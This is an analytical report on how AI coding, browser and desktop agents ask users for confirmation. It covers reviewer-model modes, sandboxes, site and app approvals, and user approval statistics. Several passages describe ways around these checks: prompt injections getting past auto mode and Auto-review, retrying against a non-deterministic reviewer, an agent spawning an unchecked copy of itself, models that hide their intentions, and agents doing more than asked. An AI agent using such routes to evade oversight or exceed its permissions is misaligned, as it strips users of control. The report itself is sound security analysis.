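Comparing the columns is more useful than comparing the products. In Codex, successful attacks were down by more than two thirds with Auto-review on. In Claude Code, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded even in bypass mode, which is about two in 2,160 attempts if all three Claude models faced the full set. The zero for auto mode therefore mostly reflects the models' own resistance and can't show how much auto mode added.

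With zero in 720 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4% if all the attempts were independent. But ten runs of the same scenario are not independent, and counting each scenario only once raises the upper limit to about 4%.

The comparison between products has further weaknesses. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. Anthropic says the results mainly measure the underlying model. The connection might also have affected how often Codex consulted Auto-review, because Codex sends a call to an outside tool for review only if the tool's labels or settings require approval. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review in the week before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change them.

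According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (2026), the researcher Rehberger got past auto mode with Opus 5 in August, in 60% to 80% of a handful of trials.

### Why a reviewer doesn't replace a sandbox

On the day auto mode appeared, Willison wrote that he was unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted his agents to run in a sandbox that restricts file access and network connections by fixed rules. He also pointed out that the default exceptions let agents install packages that a project already lists. Installing a new release of such a package looks routine even if someone has tampered with it. That morning's attack on LiteLLM, a Python package, had been of this kind.

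A reviewer model's non-determinism is a security problem because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of getting past the reviewer, and the third block brings the user back, the attacker has about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once in the first three attempts. An attacker who plants the same text where many agents will read it doesn't need to succeed in any particular session. A sandbox that blocks a connection blocks it on every attempt, unless the attacker finds a flaw in the sandbox itself. Fixed rules can still be wrong, though, and a broad allow rule for Python makes the same mistake every time.

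An overeager agent is different because it isn't searching for a way through, so catching most of its mistakes is valuable even if some get past. After the August results, Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He remained more worried about prompt injection than about accidents, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the Trajectory Labs result. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop harmful code hidden inside a third-party package, and he planned to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

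A sandbox alone leaves other gaps, since it can't distinguish wanted from unwanted deletions inside the project folder. Claude Code can combine a sandbox with a reviewer model. In auto mode, a sandboxed command has no network access by default. The agent has to name the hosts the command needs, and the reviewer considers them along with the command. If the reviewer approves, the sandbox allows access to those hosts for that command only. The reviewer can still wrongly approve a command, but the sandbox limits what that command can affect.

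None of the three companies claims that its reviewer makes an agent safe. Anthropic says auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "not a deterministic security guarantee". Trębacz and colleagues report that their own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect systems of this type ever to provide such guarantees. They also say Auto-review can't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

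Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he prefers auto mode to both bypass mode and permission prompts for most of his work. But when a session can change production infrastructure, he switches to `acceptEdits` and checks each tool call by hand.

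## How do browser and desktop agents ask for confirmation?

A shell command names a program and usually an operation, so the harness has some text to compare with the user's rules. A browser or desktop agent mostly clicks and types. The harness may receive only a click's screen position, and a click in the same place can enlarge a photo on one page and place an order on another. The effect of typed text also depends on where the agent enters it. "Yes, go ahead" does little in a search box, but in a reply to a supplier it can commit the user to a purchase.

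An allow rule for clicks would permit almost anything a website lets the user do. A rule for buttons with a certain label would be little better, since "Continue" might open the next form on one shopping site and charge the user's card on another. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, acts through the accounts the user has already signed in to, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. Its mistakes can affect the user's customers or employer without changing a file on the computer.

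Rules work better when the agent can use a connector, which links it to a service such as Gmail through a set of named tools. A rule can refer to a tool for sending email by name, which isn't possible for a click on "Send". Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that in Cowork, the company's agent for office work, Claude tries a connector first, then a browser, and operates the screen directly only if neither will work. Anthropic's reasons for this order are speed and reliability.

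### Eleven actions to buy a pair of shoes

OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which describes a browser agent from early 2025, gives the example of an agent that searches for shoes, goes to the shop's checkout and completes the purchase. The table splits a similar task into eleven actions and shows where the agent would stop to ask under each of three confirmation methods. In the table, the user is signed in to the shop, has a card saved with a separate payment company and hasn't approved any site yet.

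| Action | Per click | Per site | Per consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open a search engine | Asks | Asks | |
| 2. Type "running shoes" | Asks | | |
| 3. Press Enter | Asks | | |
| 4. Open a shop from the results | Asks | Asks | |
| 5. Choose a size | Asks | | |
| 6. Add the shoes to the cart | Asks | | |
| 7. Go to the checkout | Asks | | |
| 8. Enter the delivery address | Asks | | Asks |
| 9. Continue to the payment company's site | Asks | Asks | |
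| 10. Select the saved card | Asks | | |
| 11. Place the order | Asks | | Asks |
| **Prompts** | **11** | **3** | **2** |

When an agent asks for confirmation before every click, the user approves ten prompts before reaching the last and most important one. The first seven cover steps that are easy to undo, so they mainly train the user to keep clicking approve.

A program can easily apply per-site confirmation because it only has to read the address. But none of the three prompts shows the user which shoes the agent chose or what they cost. If the user saves all three approvals, the next purchase from the same shop goes through without a prompt.

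With per-consequence confirmation, the agent asks when the user has something to decide. OpenAI chose which actions Operator's policy would cover by weighing how much harm a mistake could do against how easily someone could reverse it. The actions that required explicit confirmation included financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. This method fails if nothing recognizes the consequence in time. If the shop's product page has a "Buy now" button that charges the saved card, for example, the purchase could happen at step 6, and an agent that expects to pay at the checkout might not ask.

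A product can combine the last two methods, which would produce five prompts here. Most of the current products do something like this.

### Sites and applications allowed in advance

Codex can work in the user's own Chrome browser through an extension. According to *The Codex Chrome Extension* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex checks a new site against a blocklist, then an allowlist. If the site is on neither, the user can allow it for the current chat, always allow it, or decline.

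Users can also stop Codex from asking before it uses websites by turning on "always allow browser content", a setting that OpenAI labels as an elevated risk. Codex still asks each time before reading the browser history, and users can't approve this permanently. The history can include internal addresses and searches from the user's other devices, and a malicious page might get Codex to copy them elsewhere.

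Claude in Chrome has manual, auto and skip modes. In manual mode, it asks before each action, but at the first prompt the user can choose "Allow all for this website" to approve the whole site instead of each click. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also describes an older version of the side panel, still in use at some companies. In that version, Claude first proposes a plan that lists the sites it will visit and the approach it will take. Approving the plan covers the listed sites, and Claude has to ask before it uses any others. One prompt can therefore replace several, and the user can see what the sites are for.

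Approving a site still gives the agent broad permission. On a webmail site, the same approval covers reading a newsletter and sending an email in the user's name. It also exposes the agent to content other people have posted there, so instructions planted in a product review can reach the agent even on a shopping site the user trusts. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* advises starting with trusted sites and avoiding those with content from unknown users.

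Desktop agents usually ask for permission separately for each application. Codex asks before it uses an app, and the user can choose "Always allow" and later withdraw that permission in the settings. OpenAI notes that macOS separately controls whether Codex can see and operate apps at all, and that shell commands and file edits still follow the sandbox and approval settings. Allowing Codex to use a text editor therefore doesn't change what it can do in the shell.

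Claude's desktop control also requires approval for each app. Panaversity's course page *Computer Use* says this approval lasts for the session, or for 30 minutes in Dispatch, a feature for assigning tasks to Claude remotely. Anthropic blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps by default, and users can block others.

Approving an app can cover even more than approving a site. If the app is a browser, one approval could cover all eleven steps of the purchase. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that Claude clicks and types on the screen without the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools, and that no sandbox separates Claude from what is on the screen.

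The software also can't fully keep the agent inside the apps the user has approved. Anthropic gives the example of a link in an email app that opens in Chrome, although the user never gave Claude access to Chrome. The software can hide the Chrome window from Claude, but it can't stop the link from opening. Opening a link can itself do harm, for example by confirming a subscription.

On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an organization's administrators can restrict Claude in Chrome to a list of sites, or block sites that an employee has allowed. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes separate controls for browser use and desktop use, which administrators can apply to everyone or to selected groups.

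### Actions that always need an answer

Both companies also treat some actions differently because of their consequences. According to Anthropic's permissions guide, Claude in Chrome needs explicit permission in every mode to change permission settings, grant authorizations, enter potentially sensitive information or delete something permanently. Even after a user chooses "Always allow actions on this site", Claude still asks before granting authorizations, entering sensitive information or downloading a file.

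Anthropic prohibits another group of actions even if the user approves them, including creating accounts, executing trades, handling sensitive card or identity data, and making purchases. This list can change: the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* still listed permanent deletion as prohibited in August 2026, but by November Claude could do it with permission. Users who had relied on that prohibition now have to read the prompt before approving a deletion.

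Anthropic's documentation is also inconsistent about purchases. The permissions guide prohibits them, but the August announcement of the new side panel says that Claude "still asks" before making one. A user who tells Claude to buy something can't tell from these pages whether it will ask for confirmation or refuse, and only a refusal protects someone who approves prompts without reading them.

Claude Duet, an app that Anthropic released as a preview on 21 October, is more clearly designed to make purchases. Inc. Russia reports that Duet reads and drafts on its own, but shows the user each message, payment, signature or deletion and waits for consent. It can't make trades or transfers between accounts, even with approval. To shop, Duet can use a virtual card in a Stripe Link wallet, where the user confirms the expense. If the wallet holds the payment until then, this confirmation doesn't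 depend on Duet identifying the action as a purchase.

According to OpenAI, its ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, asks the user to confirm high-impact actions, refuses some tasks, and has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise it on certain sites. PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT Agent* reported at the time that the user had to supervise tasks such as sending email, and that OpenAI had trained the agent to refuse bank transfers. Supervision lets the user notice a mistake before the agent asks for confirmation, but it takes up time the agent was supposed to save.

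Users can also do the sensitive step themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* says users can take over the agent's browser at any point, for instance to finish a payment. Claude can pass some sign-ins to the password manager 1Password, which fills in the login directly so the password never reaches the model. For a login, this is safer than a confirmation prompt because an approved login would still expose the password to the agent.

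In Cowork, users can also choose which connector tools need approval. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* suggests choosing "Always ask" for a tool that sends email. Claude should then ask before every use, even in skip mode. The setting covers only that tool, and Anthropic warns that Claude may get the same information through another tool without asking. By the same logic, "Always ask" on a connector's email tool wouldn't cover clicking "Send" on a webmail page.

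| Product | What users can allow in advance | What still needs an answer | Broadest way to reduce prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex in a browser | Sites, for one chat or permanently | Reading browser history | Always allow browser content |
| Codex on the desktop | Apps, permanently | Apps not yet allowed | "Always allow" for each app |
| Claude in Chrome | Sites, or a plan in the older panel | Authorizations, sensitive information, permanent deletion, permission changes | Skip mode |
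| Cowork's connectors | Individual tools | Tools set to "Always ask" | Skip mode |
| Claude on the desktop | Apps, for a session | Apps not yet allowed | Approving an app, which covers the clicks inside it |

### Trained and enforced confirmations

Browser and desktop agents ask for confirmation either because the surrounding software blocks the action until the user answers, or because the model was trained or instructed to stop and ask. The two kinds of confirmation can look identical on the screen, but they fail in different ways.

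Codex's site prompts appear to be enforced by software, which compares an address with two lists. A model that has misunderstood the task or followed a planted instruction can't change the outcome of that comparison. Such a check fails when the user has approved something too broad, when the agent reaches the same result by a route the check doesn't cover, or when the user turns the check off.

A model trained to ask for confirmation can catch actions that no list anticipates, such as clicking a "Continue" button on an unfamiliar page that will charge a card. But it can also misread the page, or be misled by hostile text into believing that the user has already agreed. When it asks, it may describe the action wrongly, so that the user approves buying one pair of shoes when the cart holds ten.

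On the desktop, Anthropic says Claude is trained to avoid stock trading, entering sensitive data and collecting facial images, but that these guardrails "aren't absolute" and users shouldn't rely on them instead of blocking sensitive apps. For Claude in Chrome, Anthropic describes the same three actions as prohibited, which suggests a firmer barrier. It doesn't explain what enforces the prohibition, so a cautious user should assume that it may also depend on the model.

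Anthropic says that in skip mode Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically, but it also says some actions need explicit permission in every mode. Taken literally, these statements conflict. The easiest way to reconcile them is to assume that Anthropic expects the model itself to make the exceptions. In that case, skip mode leaves the user with the less dependable kind of confirmation, where the model decides when to ask. Deleting files in Cowork seems better protected, because Anthropic says the user must select "Allow" before Claude can delete them.

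*Overeager Coding Agents*, as summarized in Playtech.ro's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, covers about 7,500 runs with four products and six models. Removing one sentence that required the user's consent raised the share of Claude Code runs in which the agent did more than it was asked from 0% to 17.1%. Across the study, the rate was 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's command-line agent, and 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks for permission to continue. The products differ in other ways too, so asking may not explain the whole gap. The study also did not test browsers, where an agent has to judge consequences from a page.

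Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.08% of prompt injection attacks succeeded against Claude in Chrome, running Claude Opus 4.8, in an internal test that combined known effective techniques. This is evidence of resistance to known prompt injections, but it doesn't measure how often Claude would ask before sending the wrong email in good faith.

Auto mode in the browser falls between the two kinds. The software sends an action for review whether or not the agent thinks it is risky, but a model then judges it. Anthropic says the check compares consequential actions, such as submitting a form or sending a message, with what the user originally asked for.

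This reviewer receives the latest screenshot, whereas Claude Code's reviewer doesn't receive the results of tool calls. A browser reviewer could hardly work without the page, because a click's position alone doesn't show what the click will do. But the screenshot may also contain an attacker's text, so this reviewer is less protected from such text than Claude Code's. Using the screenshot also reduces privacy, since Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check.

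### Auto mode in the Claude apps

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans over the following week. The change seems to have taken longer. Anthropic's *Release notes* have no entry for it up to 12 November, and in late November the company's guide to Cowork still described auto mode as "rolling out as the default" on these plans and on Ultra. If a person last chose manual mode in an app, that app stays in manual mode.

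Enterprise customers mostly start in manual mode, except in the Chrome side panel, where auto mode was already the default in August. The October announcement therefore changed little for people who use Claude there. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that administrators can remove auto mode or keep it available without making it the default.

The larger change affects people who start with an ordinary conversation. Anthropic has been merging chat with Cowork, so a question can become a task that uses files, connectors or a browser without the user first choosing an agent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) reports that the merged version was due to turn on by default for existing Enterprise organizations on 16 November. On the other plans, users who have never thought about permission modes may now start in auto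 mode.

Auto mode works in both Claude in Chrome and the browser built into Anthropic's desktop app. As in Claude Code, Claude goes back to asking for approval if its actions are repeatedly blocked. Some actions need explicit permission in every mode. In the shoe example, the user would no longer have to approve the search or the choice of size, but Claude should still ask before entering sensitive information.

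The new default also changes what some saved settings do. A connector tool marked "Needs approval" prompts the user in manual mode, but in auto mode it runs without a prompt unless the automated check flags the action. A tool marked "Always allow" skips that check unless its connector labels it as destructive, so a user who chose this setting to avoid repeated prompts has also exempted the tool from most automated review. Team and Enterprise plans reduce this risk by default, because members must approve, for each task, any connector tool that can make changes, regardless of their saved settings.

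Anthropic says that it used its Claude Code tests to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but that the data it published are specifically for Claude Code. The Trajectory Labs test included browser tasks, though without the safeguards in Anthropic's extension. The coding results may not carry over to browser and desktop agents, because a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but a user can't take back a message that a customer has read. For work that involves money, messages sent in the user's name or important files, Anthropic advises users to watch what Claude does or consider switching back to manual mode.

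## How many users turn confirmations off?

Part of Anthropic's case for making auto mode the default was that many people were already avoiding the prompts. Its most direct figure is that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started in bypass mode, but Anthropic didn't say how many people ran them. Other published figures count saved rules, individual tool calls or the amount of text a model handles, so they measure slightly different things.

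### Auto-approval and experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. It reports how often everyone who signed up after 19 September 2025 used "full auto-approve", which let Claude Code run without any manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic hadn't yet released auto mode, so no reviewer model approved actions in the user's place during these sessions.

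The share rose gradually, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people come to trust the agent as they use it. That may be right, but the two ends of the curve describe different groups, because only some users ever reach their 750th session. Reaching it in the five months between the sign-up cutoff and the study's publication took an average of about five sessions a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have disliked confirmation prompts from the beginning.

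Suppose 1,000 people sign up, of whom 200 auto-approve every session and 800 never do. If 100 of the auto-approvers and 150 of the others reach their 750th session, auto-approval rises from 20% of first sessions to 40% of 750th sessions, although nobody has changed their habits. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would separate the effect of users leaving from growing trust.

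The heaviest users also reached their 750th session late in the period, when they may have had better models and a newer version of Claude Code. Some of the rise could therefore come from changes in the product.

The default also matters because Claude Code started in manual mode at the time, so new users who wanted no prompts first had to find out how to turn them off. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit preferences they already had. It also found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, so users who stopped approving each action hadn't necessarily stopped monitoring it.

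### The June 2026 snapshot

In its August announcement of the new default, Anthropic published a set of figures for June.

| Share | Of what | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | Active command-line users | Manually created an allow rule for shell commands |
| 5% | Unclear | Allowed any shell command |
| A further 43% | Unclear | Created interpreter rules, such as `Bash(python:*)` |
| 62% | Users | Used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command |
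| 25% | Interactive sessions | Started in bypass mode |

The 5% and the 43% matter most for safety, because an interpreter rule lets the agent run almost any code it writes. Anthropic's wording could mean that these are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who had created an allow rule. On the first reading, 48% of active users had a rule this broad and another 1.5% had only narrower ones. On the second, about 24% of active users had a rule this broad.

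Anthropic adds that "that share" was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, but doesn't make clear whether it means people with any allow rule or only those with a broad one. Growth at that rate can't last long, because a share that starts at 49.5% would reach 100% within a year.

The 62% includes both someone who launches every session in bypass mode and someone who once chose "don't ask again" for `npm test *` but still answers every other prompt, so it isn't the share of people who had turned confirmations off. It also appears to count anyone who has ever done either. The announcement doesn't say how many of the 62% had used bypass mode.

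The 25% figure has the clearest definition, and it reflects deliberate choices, since a project's settings can't select bypass mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), users must either type an option at launch or save bypass mode as their default. A user who saves it as the default chooses once, and every later session counts toward the 25%. If one person runs 30 sessions a week in bypass mode and nine colleagues run ten each in manual mode, 25% of the sessions start in bypass mode but only 10% of the people use it.

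The figure also reflects only the mode in use when a session starts, so it leaves out people who switch to bypass mode later and includes those who switch out of it after a minute.

Anthropic used these percentages to argue that manual approval was already failing, and the argument is stronger if more people had given up on prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how many users or sessions the percentages are based on, so readers can't check the figures or resolve the ambiguities.

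### OpenAI's own staff

OpenAI found similar habits among its employees. In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues reported, without giving a percentage, that "a sizable minority" of employees who used Codex allowed every command that began with `python`. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, a command that starts another copy of Codex without the usual checks. Even if the person who saved that rule kept prompts on in the main session, the agent could avoid them all by starting a second agent.

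In Codex, an allowlist rule for `python` removes both the sandbox and the prompt, while in Claude Code the same rule may only remove prompts for commands that would have run outside the sandbox anyway.

Trębacz and colleagues also reported that most of the tokens used in the Codex desktop app within OpenAI came from Auto-review, and that its share was growing. This was a week after the public release, but employees had access earlier. OpenAI's staff therefore relied on the reviewer model for a lot of work, though most of them may not have chosen it. An agent that works overnight without stopping uses far more tokens than one that waits for its user to return, so a minority of employees could account for most of the total.

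Both findings are weak evidence about OpenAI's customers. The company's employees have unusually good access to help when something goes wrong, and some of them built Auto-review.

### Human involvement in other companies' agents

Other companies build many agents on Anthropic's models through its public API. In the February study, Anthropic could examine these agents' individual tool calls but couldn't reliably group them into sessions, so it had Claude read the context of each call and judge whether a person was involved.

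Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests the share falls because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

Involvement is a much looser standard than approval. A person who gives an instruction and then leaves the agent alone could count as involved. So could someone who wrote a message that an agent is checking for abuse, even if that person doesn't know the agent exists. When Anthropic checked samples by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats 87% and 67% as upper bounds.

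The remaining 13% of simple calls and 33% of complex ones may include calls from agents that never had a prompt to turn off, and from agents whose work a person reviews later, in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic can't see. These percentages therefore don't measure how often users turned confirmations off.

### Evidence from outside the companies

Researchers outside the companies that make these agents can't see which mode each session runs in, but some developers publish their settings files. UpGuard (2026), a cybersecurity company, collected 18,470 local Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories and counted the rules in them.

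| Commands the file allowed | Share of files |
|---|---|
| `rm`, which deletes files | 22.2% |
| `curl`, which downloads and uploads data | 21.3% |
| `git push` | 19.7% |
| Python scripts | 14.5% |
| JavaScript through Node.js | 14.4% |
| `bash`, which can run any shell command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule, perhaps partly because Claude Code's prompt offers to save only allow rules. UpGuard also points out that the prompt could suggest a broad rule, such as permission to run `python` with any arguments, so some users with such a rule will have accepted a suggestion, which takes less thought than writing the rule themselves.

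The sample leaves out most users, because developers normally keep this file out of the repository. Those who publish it may be less careful than others, or may be working on personal projects where little can go wrong. The files also don't show whether users chose bypass mode at launch or saved rules in their home folder.

The headline of UpGuard's press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), overstates its data. UpGuard counted files rather than developers, and someone with ten public projects could appear in the data ten times. The headline also describes particular permissions as unrestricted access. About a fifth of the files allowed `rm`, `curl` or `git push`, but none of these rules alone lets the agent run arbitrary programs. The rules for Python, Node.js and `bash` come closest to that, and at most 31.5% of files contained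 any of them, assuming no file contained more than one.

That ceiling gives a rough check on the June snapshot. One reading of Anthropic's figures implies that nearly everyone with an allow rule had a broad one. If so, broad rules should also be common in published files. They are less common than this reading would suggest, which slightly favors the lower reading. But the comparison is inconclusive, because UpGuard's data are five months older and a person with many projects counts as a user with a broad rule if even one of their files contains one.

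Surveys can reach people whose settings are private. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, most of whom used Claude Code, in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a prompt with a quick click would count, so these developers may still have had their prompts turned on.

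On another question, which came closer to asking about settings, 63% of respondents said they required approval or warnings before risky actions. Some of the 37% who didn't select that answer may have relied on a sandbox or restricted the agent's access in other ways. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey platform without trying to represent all developers.

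Developers in the survey also rated how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. If confirmation settings vary in the same way, estimates of how many people turn off prompts will depend heavily on who is in the sample.

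Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses activity records from Claude Code to measure supervision, not whether users turned confirmations off. It reports low supervision in 83% of the longest turns and 9% of short ones. A turn runs from one human input to the next, and supervision is low if the person was active for no more than 30% of it. A long stretch without human input will nearly always meet that definition, whatever the permission mode. Some of the long turns Jellyfish examined consisted largely of waiting for automated tests.

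### Why the figures don't form a trend

The February and June figures don't establish a trend in auto-approval because they cover different groups. The February study's rates of 20% to 40% describe recent sign-ups at two levels of experience, while the 25% in June covers interactive sessions in general. Claude Code's user base also doubled between January and mid-February, according to Anthropic, and an influx of cautious beginners can lower the overall rate even while every existing user approves fewer actions by hand.

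Anthropic also released auto mode between the two dates. Someone who switched to it from bypass mode would no longer have been counted among bypass users in June, but still wouldn't have been approving most actions. The share of sessions without routine confirmations was therefore at least as high as the share in bypass mode, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much higher.

The figures can't be added together either, for a similar reason. Each mode's share depends on whether users, sessions or tokens are counted. Suppose a team has three developers. The first works in manual mode, once chose "don't ask again" for `npm test *`, and runs four sessions in a day. The second has no saved rules and starts five short sessions in bypass mode. The third has only ever used auto mode and runs a single overnight session that uses 80% of the team's tokens.

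| What is counted | Result for this team |
|---|---|
| Users with a saved allow rule for shell commands | 33% |
| Users who have used bypass mode or "don't ask again" | 67% |
| Sessions that start in bypass mode | 50% |
| Tokens used in a model-reviewed mode | 80% |

All four percentages are correct, and they add up to 230% because one user can count in several rows. The developer in manual mode appears in the first two rows, although she still answers most of her prompts. The developer in auto mode appears only in the last row, although she answers almost none.

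### Chosen and inherited settings

Until August 2026, people on the main Claude Code plans normally saw confirmation prompts unless somebody had chosen otherwise. Bypass sessions were therefore evidence of what users, or at least their employers, were willing to do. Manual sessions were weaker evidence, because they included both people who wanted to approve each action and people who had never opened the settings.

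The new default reverses this for many users. A person in auto mode may have chosen it or kept the software's default, or their employer may have chosen it for them. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Counting this as a separate decision by each employee to give up confirmations would be wrong, since most of them may have had no part in the choice.

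Even a setting someone chose may be a poor guide to what they want. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission decisions. They advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may keep approving out of fatigue. The same caution applies to saved rules, since someone who allowed all Python commands at the end of a long day may not have wanted the rule to apply the next morning.

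Neither Anthropic's August announcement nor its October update gives the share of sessions that run in auto mode. A high share would be hard to interpret because it would include everyone who never chose a mode. The number of people who switch back to manual mode would be more informative, as would the answers to the one-time prompt about changing a saved default.

Users still have to turn on bypass mode themselves, and it runs with almost no checks. Its share of sessions can be compared over time if Anthropic keeps counting it the same way. A fall from June's 25% would suggest that users were switching from bypass mode to auto mode. If the share stayed near 25%, the new default would mostly have replaced manual approval.

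## Do people catch dangerous actions when they are asked?

Users approve nearly every permission prompt that Claude Code shows them. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. Finding out whether people catch dangerous requests also requires knowing which requests are dangerous.

### How little an approval rate shows

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and 100 of them are dangerous. Even a perfect reviewer, who refuses exactly those 100, approves 99% of requests. The table compares this reviewer with three others.

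| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and refuses only danger | 100 of 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Reads everything and also refuses some commands that don't suit the task | 100 of 100 | 200 | 97% |
| Reads nothing and refuses 3% at random | 3 of 100 | 297 | 97% |
| Reads nothing and approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 | 100% |

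The two reviewers with a 97% approval rate are very different. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it argues that such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone can't show it. If more than 3% of requests were dangerous, though, users must have approved some of the dangerous ones.

The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% means the share of refusals more than halved. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer things worth refusing. Saved allow rules should have lowered the approval rate, because they remove routine requests from the count and leave the riskier ones. Anthropic doesn't give the period or the number of prompts behind either figure. Some users also moved to auto mode between March and August, so the two figures may cover different groups of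 people.

### Why users reject more plans

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic offers this as evidence that people review other kinds of dialog more carefully than permission requests.

A plan also gives the user more to object to. It describes a whole task in plain language, and rejecting it is the normal way to get a better one. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54% when it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan shows the agent's direction and approach, which a single command such as `npm test` mostly doesn't. Users could therefore reject far more plans than commands even if they read both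 with equal care.

Some users also choose plan mode to check the work before it starts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the two rates come from the same users. The 39% figure does at least show that users don't approve every dialog.

The refusals of commands are ambiguous too. A user who refuses `npm install` may think the command is unsafe, or may not want the agent to solve the problem with another package. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users say whether they are refusing one action or the entire approach. Without that information, nobody can tell how many of the 3% were attempts to stop something dangerous.

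### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic ran an experiment that avoids this problem by planting the dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what behavior the study measured.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

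Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command (13.6%, 95% confidence interval 11.6% to 15.8%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
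|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

According to the table, requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for auto mode alone. It would also have meant asking the tester about every action.

The gain is small partly because the testers and the model tended to miss the same commands. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% (six of 116) of those it allowed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands may have been hard for anyone to recognize as dangerous. A few commands, each shown to many testers, may also account for most of the 116. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used.

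Letting the person overrule the model would have had a much larger effect. If the testers had seen only the 937 commands the model blocked, and had answered as they did in the experiment, they would have approved 800 and left 137 blocked. VS Code's Assisted permissions work roughly this way. A person who knows that a model has blocked a command may take more care than these testers did, but the experiment didn't test that.

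### Fatigue explains only part of the result

Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed about the same throughout.

Approval fatigue would produce this result. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who worked fastest and read least, and they might have missed the command early on too.

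Even near the start of the session, 83% of testers approved the command, so the prompts they had already seen can't explain most of the failures. Late encounters also can't have contributed much to the overall result. If the share of testers who caught the command never exceeded 17%, at most about 28% of testers could have seen it after the 50th prompt, because a larger group would have brought the overall catch rate below 13.6%.

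The early failures need another explanation. Testers may have already been used to approving prompts in other software, not understood the command, or not cared what happened to a test machine.

### Would real users do better?

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so even one who understood that a command would delete the home folder might have approved it as harmless in a test environment. Auto mode's instructions include no exception for test environments. A developer who approved the same command on her own project would lose her own files, and she may also recognize the name of a live database that a tester would not know.

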